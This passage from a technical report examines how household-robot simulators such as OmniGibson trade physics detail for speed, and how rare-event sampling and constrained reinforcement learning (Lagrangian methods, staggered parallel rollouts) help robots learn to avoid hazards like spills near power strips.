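| Everything on | 24 | 41.7 | 11 | 90.9 |
| Without fluid and cloth | 58 | 17.2 | 26 | 38.5 |
| Also without object-state updates | 77 | 13.0 | 55 | 18.2 |
| Also without the robot | 90 | 11.1 | 60 | 16.7 |

Fluid and cloth take up 24.4 of the 41.7 milliseconds needed to compute each step in the smaller scene and 52.4 of the 90.9 in the larger one, or nearly 60% in both. Each step covers a sixtieth of a second of simulated time, about 17 milliseconds. With everything on, the smaller scene runs at 40% of real-time speed and the larger at 18%. Without fluid and cloth, the smaller scene runs at almost real-time speed.

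Part of the difference may come from running physics on the GPU. BEHAVIOR's *Speed Optimization* explains that OmniGibson has to do this to simulate particles and fluids, and that it slows the simulator down. As NVIDIA's warehouse benchmark showed, a CPU can be faster for a single scene with few moving parts, so switching off fluid and cloth may also have saved time on the solid objects. The test also doesn't measure how much a spill slows the simulation, because the robot stays still and doesn't pour anything.

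Object states take more time to update than such simple rules might suggest. Updating them takes about 4 milliseconds per step with 81 objects and 20 with 621. A GPU-parallel simulator that produces 94,000 steps per second spends about a hundredth of a millisecond on each, so it couldn't maintain that speed with updates this slow. But these timings cover every object state, including spatial ones such as whether one object is inside another, which OmniGibson determines by casting rays through the scene. They are also weak evidence of how long the current temperature code takes, since it runs three small GPU programs on arrays covering all objects in all scenes. That should be fast, though BEHAVIOR's code documentation gives no timing for it.

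Wijmans and colleagues' navigation training, which took under three days in Habitat, would take about 19 days on 64 machines each running at 24 steps per second.

### Rendering in a real training run

When a policy uses several cameras, images can take more time than physics. *Accelerating the “ImageNet Moment” of Embodied AI* (RLinf, May 2026) describes how the developers of RLinf, a reinforcement-learning framework, sped up training in OmniGibson. Six simulator processes, each running two copies of the environment, shared three RTX 4090 D GPUs, while a fourth GPU ran a VLA model. At first, each step took 1,028.7 milliseconds, and the simulator alone took 473.4.

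Much of this computation was unnecessary. OmniGibson maintained unused display windows and produced depth and segmentation images that the model didn't use. Removing them made data collection 4.8 times faster. The model also chose actions in batches, for example 32 at a time, and received a new image only at the end of each batch. RLinf stopped rendering the images in between, which made collection another 3.3 times faster. Running the model on some scenes while the simulator advanced others gave a further speedup of 1.6 times. Together these changes cut the time per step to 41.2 milliseconds, with 13.2 for the simulator alone.

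The physics and the checks for reward and failure still ran at every step, so an accident in the middle of a batch could affect the reward. But the robot couldn't see the accident until the batch ended. At 60 steps per second, 32 actions last about half a second, which is long enough for a glass to fall off a counter. Faster simulation doesn't remove this delay, because it comes from how the model chooses its actions.

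These times are consistent with Li and colleagues' table. Their test rendered a single small image, so physics took a large share of the time, whereas RLinf's original set-up rendered so many images that switching off fluid would probably have made little difference. Most of the unnecessary rendering has since been removed, so physics now takes a larger share.

RLinf's figures are hard to convert into throughput. The system produces about 290 environment steps per second if each timed step advances all 12 copies, and about 24 if it advances only one. Either rate is far below the 82,000 steps per second that Isaac Lab achieved while training a walking humanoid. Memory limits the number of copies, since one simulator instance still needs 8.2 gigabytes of GPU memory, down from 11.5.

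The BEHAVIOR developers have adopted RLinf's changes. In September 2026, BEHAVIOR (2026) announced that OmniGibson could also run several scenes at once through its standard interface. But it advised entrants in its robot competition not to use tiled rendering, which lets Isaac Lab produce images for thousands of cameras, because its visual artefacts might confuse their policies.

### Which hazards need which layer

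Household hazards fall into three classes by what a simulator must compute to detect harm. For a geometric hazard, it needs only positions and contacts. For a rule-based hazard, it also needs a stored property, such as temperature, or a threshold, such as the force that breaks a glass. For a material hazard, it must compute how something flows, folds or stretches.

| Hazard | What decides whether harm occurs | Class |
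|---|---|---|
| The robot's arm hits a cat | Position and contact | Geometric |
| A knife sticks out over the edge of a counter | Position | Geometric |
| A towel lies beside a lit burner | Distance, burner setting and temperature | Rule-based |
| The robot leaves the stove on | Burner setting and elapsed time | Rule-based |
| A glass falls onto tiles | Contact force and breaking threshold | Rule-based |
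| A tablecloth snags and pulls dishes to the floor | Folding and tension of the cloth | Material |
| Oil slops out of a pan | Movement of the liquid | Material |
| Water runs into a live power strip | Movement of the liquid, then a rule for electrical harm | Material and rule-based |

Breakage, like heat, follows a rule that a fast simulator could copy without simulating particles of water or cloth. Simpler programs have used temperature rules for years. An old version of AI2-THOR, another household simulator, gave each object one of three temperatures: hot, cold or room temperature. An object placed on a switched-on burner automatically became hot, according to AI2-THOR's *Material Properties*. This rule is too crude to predict when a towel will ignite, but it is enough to signal to a robot that it has put the towel in a dangerous place.

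These rules take little compute, which weakens the case for a rich simulator when fire or breakage is the main concern. OmniGibson models fire as a threshold on one number per object, so its fire would be little more realistic than that of a fast simulator with the same rule. OmniGibson's advantage here is that it offers more household objects with the relevant properties already filled in, which saves the designer a lot of work.

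It is harder to write a rule for spills and snagged cloth. In the pouring example, a designer could guess at a safe distance and penalise the robot whenever it tilts a full jug within, say, 30 centimetres of the power strip. The robot would learn to keep that distance, which would prevent many dangerous pours. But the rule would also penalise a careful pour at 20 centimetres that wets nothing, and it would miss water that runs half a metre along the counter.

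When water is modeled as particles, the simulator computes where it goes, but the designer still chooses how much counts as harm. By default, OmniGibson counts an object as covered only when more than 50 particles touch it. Chang and colleagues' benchmark represents water with thirteen spheres, too few to reach that threshold. A little water in the wrong place can short-circuit a real power strip, so a designer should probably set a lower threshold for power strips than for floors or towels.

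The class of a hazard also depends on the precaution the robot has to learn. If the robot has to move the strip away before pouring, the hazard is almost entirely geometric, because the program can check the distance between the strip and the glass when the jug starts to tilt. The fluid particles are necessary only if the robot has to pour beside a strip it can't move.

### IS-Bench and its ready-made skills

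A safety test built in OmniGibson may not exercise its physics. IS-Bench, a household safety benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has 161 OmniGibson scenarios containing 388 risks. An agent chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or placing one object on top of another, and its plans use between 2 and 15 of them. Lu and colleagues model the skills so that the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome. An agent that decides to pour doesn't control the angle of the jug and gets no practice at avoiding a splash.

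About 24% of the safety conditions apply before a risky action, such as clearing flammable objects away from a burner before lighting it. The rest apply afterwards, such as switching off the stove after cooking. Most of these checks need only positions and object states, which a much simpler simulator could provide.

Lu and colleagues also selected risks in a way that favours simple physics. GPT-4o proposed safety principles for the BEHAVIOR-1K scenes, and the researchers then removed risks that were exceedingly rare or difficult to simulate. Of the ten remaining categories, breakage, slipping and sharp objects were the least common. This filtering makes sense for a planning benchmark, but it excludes many of the hazards that someone might want a detailed simulator for.

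Still, none of the tested models completed even 40% of the tasks safely. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models failing to notice or recognise the risks. Better simulation of liquids wouldn't correct that, though clear images of a stain or a glowing burner might help.

### How entrants train for the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, uses much more of the physics. Its robots use both arms and move through whole houses, and the tasks include pouring, wiping, spraying and cooking.

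Li and colleagues' early experiments show why reinforcement learning has difficulty with such tasks. They trained policies for 30,000 steps on three chores: putting decorations in a drawer, collecting rubbish and wiping a table. A policy that controlled the robot's joints directly from camera images never completed any of them. A policy that chose among ready-made skills succeeded in 42% to 77% of attempts, depending on the chore, but it used simplified grasping, and its success fell to zero when the test required fully physical grasping. The experiments rewarded policies only for reaching parts of the goal, so a policy that never reached one had nothing to learn from. They also used very little data. Tomilin and colleagues' safety experiments ran for more than 16,000 times as many steps. The failure therefore reflects the computation needed to practise in OmniGibson as much as the limits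 of reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations reduce trial and error. Human operators steer the simulated robot through a chore, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. For the first challenge, BEHAVIOR (2025) provided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks, lasting more than 1,200 hours. BEHAVIOR (2026) provided 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, lasting 1,950 hours, and two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, as starting points.

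The winning entry in 2025 scored 26%. According to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the score is the fraction of sub-goals a policy completes, so 26% includes credit for unfinished tasks. The winner adapted π0.5, and *Openpi Comet*, a report on another entry, also describes adapting an existing foundation model.

Reinforcement learning can then improve a policy that already has some ability. RLinf used a version of the Openpi Comet model for its speed tests, and its 25-fold speed-up makes this second stage much more practical. The 2026 rules allowed one second of computing per step and about 10.85 hours for the longest task, which implies about 39,000 steps. Even at 24 steps per second, one attempt of that length still takes 27 minutes.

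A robot can learn little about accidents from either the demonstrations or the score. Demonstrations in the 2026 collection average about six minutes, and skilled operators presumably cause few accidents, such as fires, in that time. The recordings may show good habits, such as keeping a full glass upright, but they rarely show what happens when those habits are neglected. The score counts only the goal conditions, so a robot that fills the glass but floods the counter loses no points unless the goal includes a dry counter.

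## How often a training run meets a rare hazard

A robot that learns by trial and error has to run into a hazard, or come close to it, before it can learn about the danger from rewards and penalties. How often this happens depends on how many episodes the simulator runs and how often the hazard appears in them.

### Counting encounters

Suppose that a live power strip lies beside the glass in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. An encounter here means that the dangerous situation is present, whether or not any harm follows. For a run of n episodes:

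expected encounters = np

chance of no encounter = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

relative error of the estimated hazard rate ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

The second line multiplies the chances that each episode lacks the hazard. The third divides the standard deviation of the count across runs, about √(np), by the average count, np, to give the relative error. Estimating the rate to within about 10% therefore takes 100 encounters. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that this precision would require 100 billion episodes for a failure with a probability of one in a billion.

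Now let p be 1 in 10,000 and let each episode last 500 steps. The table compares a simulator running at 24 steps per second, as OmniGibson did with every feature on, with one running at a million:

| | 24 steps per second | 1,000,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per day | 4,150 | 173 million |
| Encounters per day | 0.4 | 17,280 |
| Chance of a day with no encounter | 66% | Practically zero |
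| Time for a 95% chance of at least one | 7 days | 15 seconds |
| Time to estimate the rate to within about 10% | 241 days | 8 minutes |

This is only an illustration, because the speeds come from different tasks and hardware. Isaac Lab reaches roughly a million steps per second when simulating a pole balanced on a cart, with no kitchen or water.

Rare failures are as hard to find in testing as in training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. The final policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as the training run would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls. They also compared 50 versions of the policy from different points in training. Ordinary testing couldn't rank 36 of them because none of the 36 fell during the test.

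### Placing the hazard deliberately

If the designer puts the strip beside the glass in one out of ten episodes in the slow simulator, the robot encounters it about 415 times a day. This reduces the fast simulator's advantage from roughly 42,000-fold to 42-fold, if the hazard still appears at its natural frequency in the fast simulator.

The fast simulator's designer can also place the strip deliberately, which restores the original ratio, but the ratio then matters less. If the robot needs only a few thousand varied examples to learn to move power strips, the slow simulator can supply them in a week or two, though 100,000 would take it 241 days. Placing the hazard makes each episode more useful, but it doesn't help a robot that first needs hundreds of millions of steps to learn to pour.

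Encounters also produce fewer accidents as the robot improves. If every spill reached the strip, a robot that spills one pour in 50 would wet it about eight times a day in those 415 scenes. Once the robot spills only one pour in 500, it would have less than one accident a day to learn from. The designer can then start some episodes closer to the accident, for example with the jug too full or already tilting.

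The placed hazards also need to vary. Uesato and colleagues tested each policy on the situations where it had failed during training. This often found failures quickly, but one humanoid policy passed all of those cases and still fell in others. Similarly, a robot that always sees a white strip to the left of the glass may learn to avoid only that arrangement.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse why learning algorithms have trouble with rare events even when they have plenty of data. At each update, the algorithm estimates a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, by averaging over a batch of data. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the data has any bearing on safety. The rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average, but it still adds noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions,

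variance using all the data ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × variance using only the safety-critical data

If one moment in a million is critical, the gradient's variance is at least a million times greater than necessary. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Halving ρ, the probability that a moment is critical, doubles the lower bound on the variance. Their proof assumes that critical and ordinary moments produce gradients of similar size, which they consider roughly true early in training.

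An experiment with simulated traffic supports the idea. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the vehicles around a self-driving car to make it crash, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. They discarded every step at which a crash within about a second was not a realistic possibility. This removed 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The algorithm learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but made no progress when it used all the data.

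A household robot's designer can't discard ordinary episodes so freely, because the robot uses them to learn how to pour. Feng and colleagues could discard them because their vehicles' only goal was to cause crashes. In a 2022 draft of their article, Liu and Feng argue that the critical data for training a driving policy must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the algorithm can compare actions that avoided harm with actions that caused it. For the pouring robot, near misses would include pours that stopped just short of the strip.

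### Importance sampling and excessive caution

Placing the strip in a tenth of all episodes distorts every average that the algorithm computes from them. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each episode's result by a weight:

weight = probability under ordinary conditions ÷ probability in the simulator

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses a simple version in which only the frequency of the rare event changes. In the kitchen, an episode with the strip has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001, and an episode without it has a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If the robot wets the strip in a fifth of the episodes that contain one, the raw accident rate is 2%, and multiplying it by 0.001 gives the true rate of 2 in 100,000. The slow simulator would produce about 83 accidents in a day, enough to estimate the rate to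 within about 11%. Without deliberate placement of the strip, it would produce one accident every 12 days on average.

Frank and colleagues also worked out how often to simulate the event. Their algorithm adjusts the event's simulated frequency to match its share of the total expected rewards and penalties. They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm raised this rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's long-run value settled quickly, while the standard method's estimates fluctuated widely. The approach requires that the designer know the event's true probability and that the event not depend on the agent's actions. The strip's position at the start of an episode meets the second condition, but a spill doesn't, because it depends on how the robot pours.

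Without the correction, a robot can learn to be too cautious. Suppose its vision system recognises 95% of power strips but mistakes another object for a strip in 5% of the scenes without one. If a tenth of the training scenes contain strips, an apparent strip is real 68% of the time. In homes where only one scene in 10,000 contains a strip, about one apparent strip in 530 is real. A robot that learned from the training scenes would keep interrupting its work to deal with harmless objects. Liu and Feng warn of the same problem in driving, where overestimating how often other road users behave dangerously leads to overly conservative decisions.

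Deliberately placing strips does little harm if the robot recognises them reliably, because it should then move a strip before pouring however common strips are. The distortion is greatest when the robot has to guess whether a strip is there, for example because a toaster hides part of the counter. Weighting restores the true odds, but also the true average penalty, in which a rare hazard counts for little unless the designer sets a very large penalty for the accident.

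### Why weights explode over long episodes

The strip needs only one weight per episode because the designer decides at the start whether it is there. Other hazards, such as a pet jumping onto the counter or a person bumping the robot's arm, can arise at any moment. If the simulator makes these more likely at every step, the episode's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps.

Suppose a bump normally occurs at 1% of steps and the designer doubles this to 2%. Each step with a bump has a weight of 0.5, and each step without one has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01. Over 500 steps, an episode with five bumps has a weight of about 4.8 and one with fifteen has a weight of about 0.004. The first counts more than 1,100 times as much as the second, so a few episodes can dominate the average.

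The mean squared weight measures how much data this wastes. Here it is about 13, so 1,300 weighted episodes estimate something unrelated to the bumps about as precisely as 100 ordinary ones. If the episodes were ten times as long, the mean squared weight would be about 100 billion, and the weighted average would be useless.

A braking experiment shows how misleading such averages can be. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated a car whose obstacle detector had to miss the vehicle ahead many times in a row to cause a crash. In their introductory example, a detector that misses 1% of images, at 20 images per second, has a chance of only 1 in 10⁴⁰ of missing everything for a full second. (This assumes that the misses are independent. A real detector that fails to see a dark car in one image will probably miss it in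 the next, so the real danger could be much greater.)

In the experiment, 10,000 ordinary simulations produced no crashes. A simple hand-made sampling rule produced crashes in 77 of 100 runs, and its weighted estimate of the crash probability was about 3 in 10⁴⁸. A rule that adapted to the distance between the cars produced crashes in 52 of 100 runs, and its estimate was about 5 in 10¹⁵, roughly 10³³ times higher. Most of the simple rule's crashes came from extremely unlikely sequences of misses, so they revealed almost nothing about how crashes would normally happen.

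Changing normal driving as little as possible helps limit how much the weights vary. In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, and only selected vehicles make dangerous moves at selected moments. Normal steps have a weight of 1, so they add no variation. Crashes became about 20,000 times more common, but the number of tests needed fell only about 2,100-fold, probably because the weights still varied a good deal from crash to crash.

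### Searching for failures and measuring risk

Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how often failures occur. Uesato and colleagues did both by training a neural network to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall. The finished policy fell too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used falls from earlier, weaker versions of it. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The search took 33 episodes on average for the median policy, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. It took 76 minutes, including training the network, instead of 77 hours.

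Measuring the risk requires samples from every kind of failure, and the saving for this task was only 34-fold. Uesato and colleagues sampled each starting position with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, which minimises the variance of the estimate when the predictions are accurate. The method works only if the final policy fails in much the same ways as the earlier policies. A robot that stops knocking over glasses but begins to grip them too tightly would not meet this condition.

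Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also change what happens during an episode. Their algorithm treats the surroundings as an adversary, such as another driver at a junction, and learns which actions lead to a crash. The table compares the number of episodes needed with ordinary and with targeted sampling:

| Study | What it tested | Failure probability per episode | Ordinary sampling | Targeted sampling |
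|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Car on a winding track | About 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Humanoid standing | About 1 in 110,000 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Car turning left | 1.7 in a million | 1.76 million | About 1,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Car driving 400 metres on a highway | 1.6 in 10 million | 190 million | 91,000 |

The savings aren't directly comparable because the studies used different standards. Uesato and colleagues required an estimate within a factor of three of the truth, while Feng and colleagues required a margin of error of 30%. Xu and colleagues' 1.76 million is only the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. Their estimates were also rough. Over five runs, the average was about 1.1 in a million too high, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.9 in a million, which is larger than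 the crash probability itself.

A targeted method can also miss an entire kind of failure. Corso and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pendulum. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, with a probability of about 2 in 100,000. Estimates from 50,000 ordinary episodes were off by about 100% on average. A single learned sampling rule tended to sample falls on only one side, so its estimate was about half the true risk. Using two rules, each specialised in one side, reduced the average error to 10%.

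In a worse case, Xu and colleagues found that a competing method crashed the car even more often than theirs did, yet estimated the crash probability as close to zero. Its results hardly varied from run to run, so a tester could easily have mistaken them for precise ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the rest.

Including some ordinary episodes limits how large the weights can get. If half the episodes come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 2. This didn't improve Corso and colleagues' results, because their ordinary episodes almost never contained a fall. But ordinary episodes also show whether a household robot has become too cautious.

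Near misses can guide the search when accidents are too rare. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) replaces a yes-or-no record of whether the car crashed with a continuous measure, the shortest time to collision during the run. In the kitchen, the measure could be the smallest distance between the water and the strip. A search can first look for pours that come within 20 centimetres, then 10, then 1. Fidelity helps here because simulating where the water spreads makes it possible to distinguish a near miss from a safe pour.

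### Training on rare events

All of these studies estimate the risk of an existing policy, and none trains a safer one. Feng and colleagues trained the traffic around the car but left improving the car's own driving to future work, as did Xu and colleagues.

Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, extended importance sampling to training, for computer networks rather than robots. Their algorithm learns where to run a mobile user's software and whether to keep a backup on another server. It trains in a simulator where servers fail more often than in reality, and it weights each update to correct for the difference. They prove that the basic version converges to the best policy for the true failure rate, so it doesn't keep more backups than the real risk justifies. Like Frank and colleagues, they assume that failures don't depend on the agent's actions. The proof would therefore apply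 to a strip that is sometimes on the counter, but not to a spill caused by the robot.

In driving, recent work mostly tries to concentrate training on dangerous moments. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that disturbs it. The adversary can make only a limited number of attacks, so it has to learn which few moments are most likely to lead to a collision. The policy learns to balance safety with efficiency, which should discourage the excessive caution that constant attacks could produce. However, limiting the attacks doesn't restore the true odds of a hazard the way weighting does.

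*ScenePilot* (2026) trains a network that predicts the risk of a collision at each moment. Because collisions are rare in normal traffic, a separate policy learns to create dangerous encounters while the risk network learns from them. The network also receives a signal based on distance, so it can learn from near misses. Training took 400,000 steps across eight kinds of scenario. Even at 24 steps per second, a detailed household simulator could run that many steps in less than five hours, so it could probably supply enough data to train a similar warning system. Training a complete policy would take far longer.

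Examples of rare events can also come from recordings. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) scores moments of recorded driving by how unusual the driver's action was, on the assumption that emergency braking and sharp swerves are often responses to danger. One unusual action can raise the score of the whole scene, which lets the policy learn from what led up to it. The same method could find moments in household demonstrations when an operator caught a slipping glass. But unusual actions aren't always responses to danger, and a robot can't learn how a fire starts from recordings that contain no fires.

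### Hazards that nobody included

A designer can place only hazards that they have thought of and that the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no rule for hot oil spattering when water hits it, importance sampling can't help, because a weight can only adjust the frequency of events that occur in the simulation.

Automated search can find dangerous combinations that the designer didn't foresee, but only among the things that the designer allows to vary. Uesato and colleagues' driving search varied the shape of the track and counted collisions with walls, so it couldn't have revealed that the car skids in rain. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model of the obstacle detector left out false alarms and influences that are probably important, such as weather and time of day.

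Throughput matters most for accidents that the simulator can produce but nobody has listed. Suppose an unexpected arrangement of objects causes an accident in one episode out of a million. The designer can't make it more common without knowing about it. The slow simulator would produce it about once every 241 days, and the fast one about 173 times a day. A rich simulator, however, can produce more kinds of unlisted accident because it includes water and cloth. Either simulator will record an accident only if the program classifies the result as harmful.

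If the slow simulator runs for a day without an accident, the tester can be 95% confident that the accident rate in the simulated kitchen is below about 1 in 1,400 episodes. Estimating the risk in real homes would also require knowing how often each hazard occurs there. Feng and colleagues could draw on large collections of ordinary driving data. The designer of a household robot would need similar data on where people leave power strips, and a tenfold error in how often a strip is present would make the estimated risk from it wrong by the same factor.

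Liu and Feng suggest that better generalisation might partly make up for missing examples. They point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and that models trained on large amounts of text and images can add knowledge from outside the driving data. A robot with such a model might recognise the danger of water near hot oil without having seen the accident. However, the models that Lu and colleagues tested in household scenes often missed risks, so designers can't yet rely on general knowledge to cover hazards their simulators leave out.

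## How safe reinforcement learning uses many short parallel rollouts

Safe learning algorithms usually apply a cost limit to whole episodes, which may last 1,000 steps. A GPU simulator often runs thousands of copies of the environment for only about ten steps each between policy updates, so the data for an update rarely include the cost of an entire episode. Researchers have largely solved this problem for common hazards, but a limit on average cost still gives very little weight to rare ones.

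### The Lagrangian method

A standard way to enforce a cost limit is the Lagrangian method, which treats cost as a fine and adjusts the size of the fine during training. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Here J_R is the policy's average reward per episode, J_C is its average cost per episode, d is the cost limit, and λ is the penalty weight, which can't fall below zero. Training repeats three steps:

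1. Run the current policy and measure its average episode cost.
2. Add η × (measured cost − d) to λ, where η is a small learning rate. This raises the weight if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.
3. Update the policy to favour actions that bring more reward after subtracting λ times their cost.

Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the robot's average cost per episode is 65. After one round, λ is 0.4. A shortcut that gains 1 unit of reward but adds 2 units of cost is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so the robot still takes it. After a second round at the same average cost, λ is 0.8 and the shortcut is worth −0.6, so the policy begins to avoid it. If the average cost later drops to 5, λ falls by 0.2 per round.

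The method tends to overshoot. As long as the cost exceeds the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the penalty may be so high that the robot becomes overly cautious. Ji and colleagues saw such swings when they compared 16 algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium. The Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than constrained policy optimisation (CPO) did. At each update, CPO searches for the best small policy change that is predicted to satisfy the limit, rather than gradually adjusting a penalty.

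A PID controller, the kind of feedback rule that keeps an oven at a set temperature, reduces the swings by also responding to the size of the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that estimates and cancels disturbances, and finds that the classic and PID methods have the form of special cases of the new method. All of these controllers need an up-to-date measurement of the cost.

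### Ten steps of a thousand-step episode

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies what happens when that measurement is missing. By default, its experiments run 2,000 copies of an environment for ten steps between updates, with episodes of 1,000 steps. If all the copies start together, they finish together once every 100 updates, so a run of 500 updates produces new episode costs only five times.

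Between those times, the algorithm has to reuse the last measurement. In the example above, a cost of 65 would raise λ by 0.4 at each of the next 100 updates, to a total of 40, even if the robot had become safe after the first few. Even a newly completed episode doesn't measure a single policy, because 100 successive versions of the policy each controlled ten of its steps.

Longer rollouts would help, but short ones let the algorithm update the policy more often for the same amount of data. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that starting all copies together also harms ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no cost limit, because each batch of data then covers only a narrow part of the task. Thousands of robots learning to pour would all reach for the jug in one batch and all pour in a later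 one, so the policy would keep adapting to the most recent stage. Starting the copies at different points in the task made training faster and the final policies better.

Safe learning on GPUs had mostly avoided the problem because, as Lim and Yoo note, the tasks available on Isaac Gym have short episodes, so a rollout covers much more of each episode. Ji and colleagues included a set of tasks built on Isaac Gym, often called Safe Isaac Gym, in which one robot hand throws a ball to another. The robot incurs a cost whenever certain joints of a forefinger bend outside a permitted range.

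Dividing the limit by the episode's length also avoids waiting for complete episodes. Tomilin and colleagues do this in CRAX, which uses 2,048 copies and rollouts of eight steps. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025 per step, which the algorithm can compare with the average cost in any batch. The comparison is fair only if the batch covers every stage of the task. If all the robots were still reaching for the jug, the batch would contain no spills and the policy would look safe.

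### Assembling an episode from short pieces

Lim and Yoo divide the 2,000 copies into 100 groups of 20. The first group begins at step 0 of the episode, the next at step 10, and so on up to step 990. Every batch then contains 20 examples of each step, all produced by the current policy. The algorithm averages the cost within each group and adds up the 100 averages:

estimated episode cost = sum over all groups of (average cost of the group's ten steps)

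If the robots in 90 groups incur no cost and those in the other ten incur an average of 2.7 per robot, the estimate is 27. The algorithm gets a new estimate at every update, even though no robot has completed an episode.

With only 20 robots per group, the estimate could be too low by chance. Lim and Yoo therefore require the estimate plus a safety margin to stay below the limit. The main part of the margin allows for sampling error:

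margin = √(2S² ln(2/δ) ÷ E) + 7R ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(E − 1))

E is the number of copies, and δ is the accepted probability that the margin is too small, here 0.05. The algorithm multiplies the cost of each ten-step rollout by 100 to make it comparable to the cost of a whole episode. S² is the variance of these scaled costs, and R is their largest possible value, which is 1,000 if each step has a cost of either 0 or 1.

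If one robot in 40 spends its whole rollout in a hazard and the others incur no cost, the estimated episode cost is 25. The margin is about 13.8 with 2,000 copies, 5.8 with 8,000 and 2.6 with 32,000. With few copies, the algorithm can't measure the robot's cost precisely, so the robot has to behave much more safely than the limit requires.

A smaller correction adjusts for where the robots are when a rollout begins. A robot at step 500 may be in a dangerous spot because an earlier policy took it there. Lim and Yoo train a network to estimate how much this distorts the cost. In their tests, this correction had little effect by itself, and the sampling margin accounted for most of the improvement.

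They tested the method on Point/Goal, in which a simple robot travels to a series of goals on a floor with eight circular hazards. Every step inside a hazard costs 1, and the limit is 25 per episode. The table gives results for CPO, averaged over eight training runs:

| Starting points | Copies | Safety margin | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 2,000 | No | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| Staggered | 2,000 | No | 14.6 | 27.1 |
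| Staggered | 2,000 | Yes | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered | 8,000 | No | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Staggered | 8,000 | Yes | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Staggered | 32,000 | Yes | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Staggering the starts halves the cost with almost no loss of reward, but the cost stays slightly above the limit. Adding the margin brings the cost well below the limit but halves the reward. With 8,000 copies, the margin is narrower, and the robot earns more reward than in the original set-up while staying within the limit.

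Part of that gain comes from extra data. All the runs had 500 updates, so with ten-step rollouts, 8,000 copies produced 40 million steps and 2,000 produced 10 million. Extra copies were still a better use of computing than longer rollouts. Running 2,000 copies for 40 steps gives as much data per update as running 8,000 copies for ten, but it reached a reward of only 16.4 with the margin and took about a quarter longer.

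The parallel method generally learned less per step than conventional training, which uses fewer copies and complete episodes. But with 8,000 copies, it reached similar rewards in much less clock time and kept closer to the cost limit. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, 4,000 copies matched conventional training and 8,000 surpassed it.

The best method therefore depends on the simulator. When each step takes little compute, it makes sense to use more steps to finish training sooner. Training in a detailed simulator that can run only a dozen copies at a few dozen steps per second should probably use complete episodes, because each step takes a lot of compute and there are too few copies to cover every stage of the task at once.

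### What CRAX gained from 500 million steps

Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX with that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few parallel copies of the simulation, but it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid and around 1 million for two simpler robots. The full set of experiments took two weeks with CRAX on one H100 GPU, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

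They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps per run. In the table, a result counts as safe if the average episode cost is below 25. The last column counts how often each algorithm earned the highest reward among the safe ones:

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe results | Highest safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
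| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian method | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian method with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of its cost budget remains | 25% | 1 |
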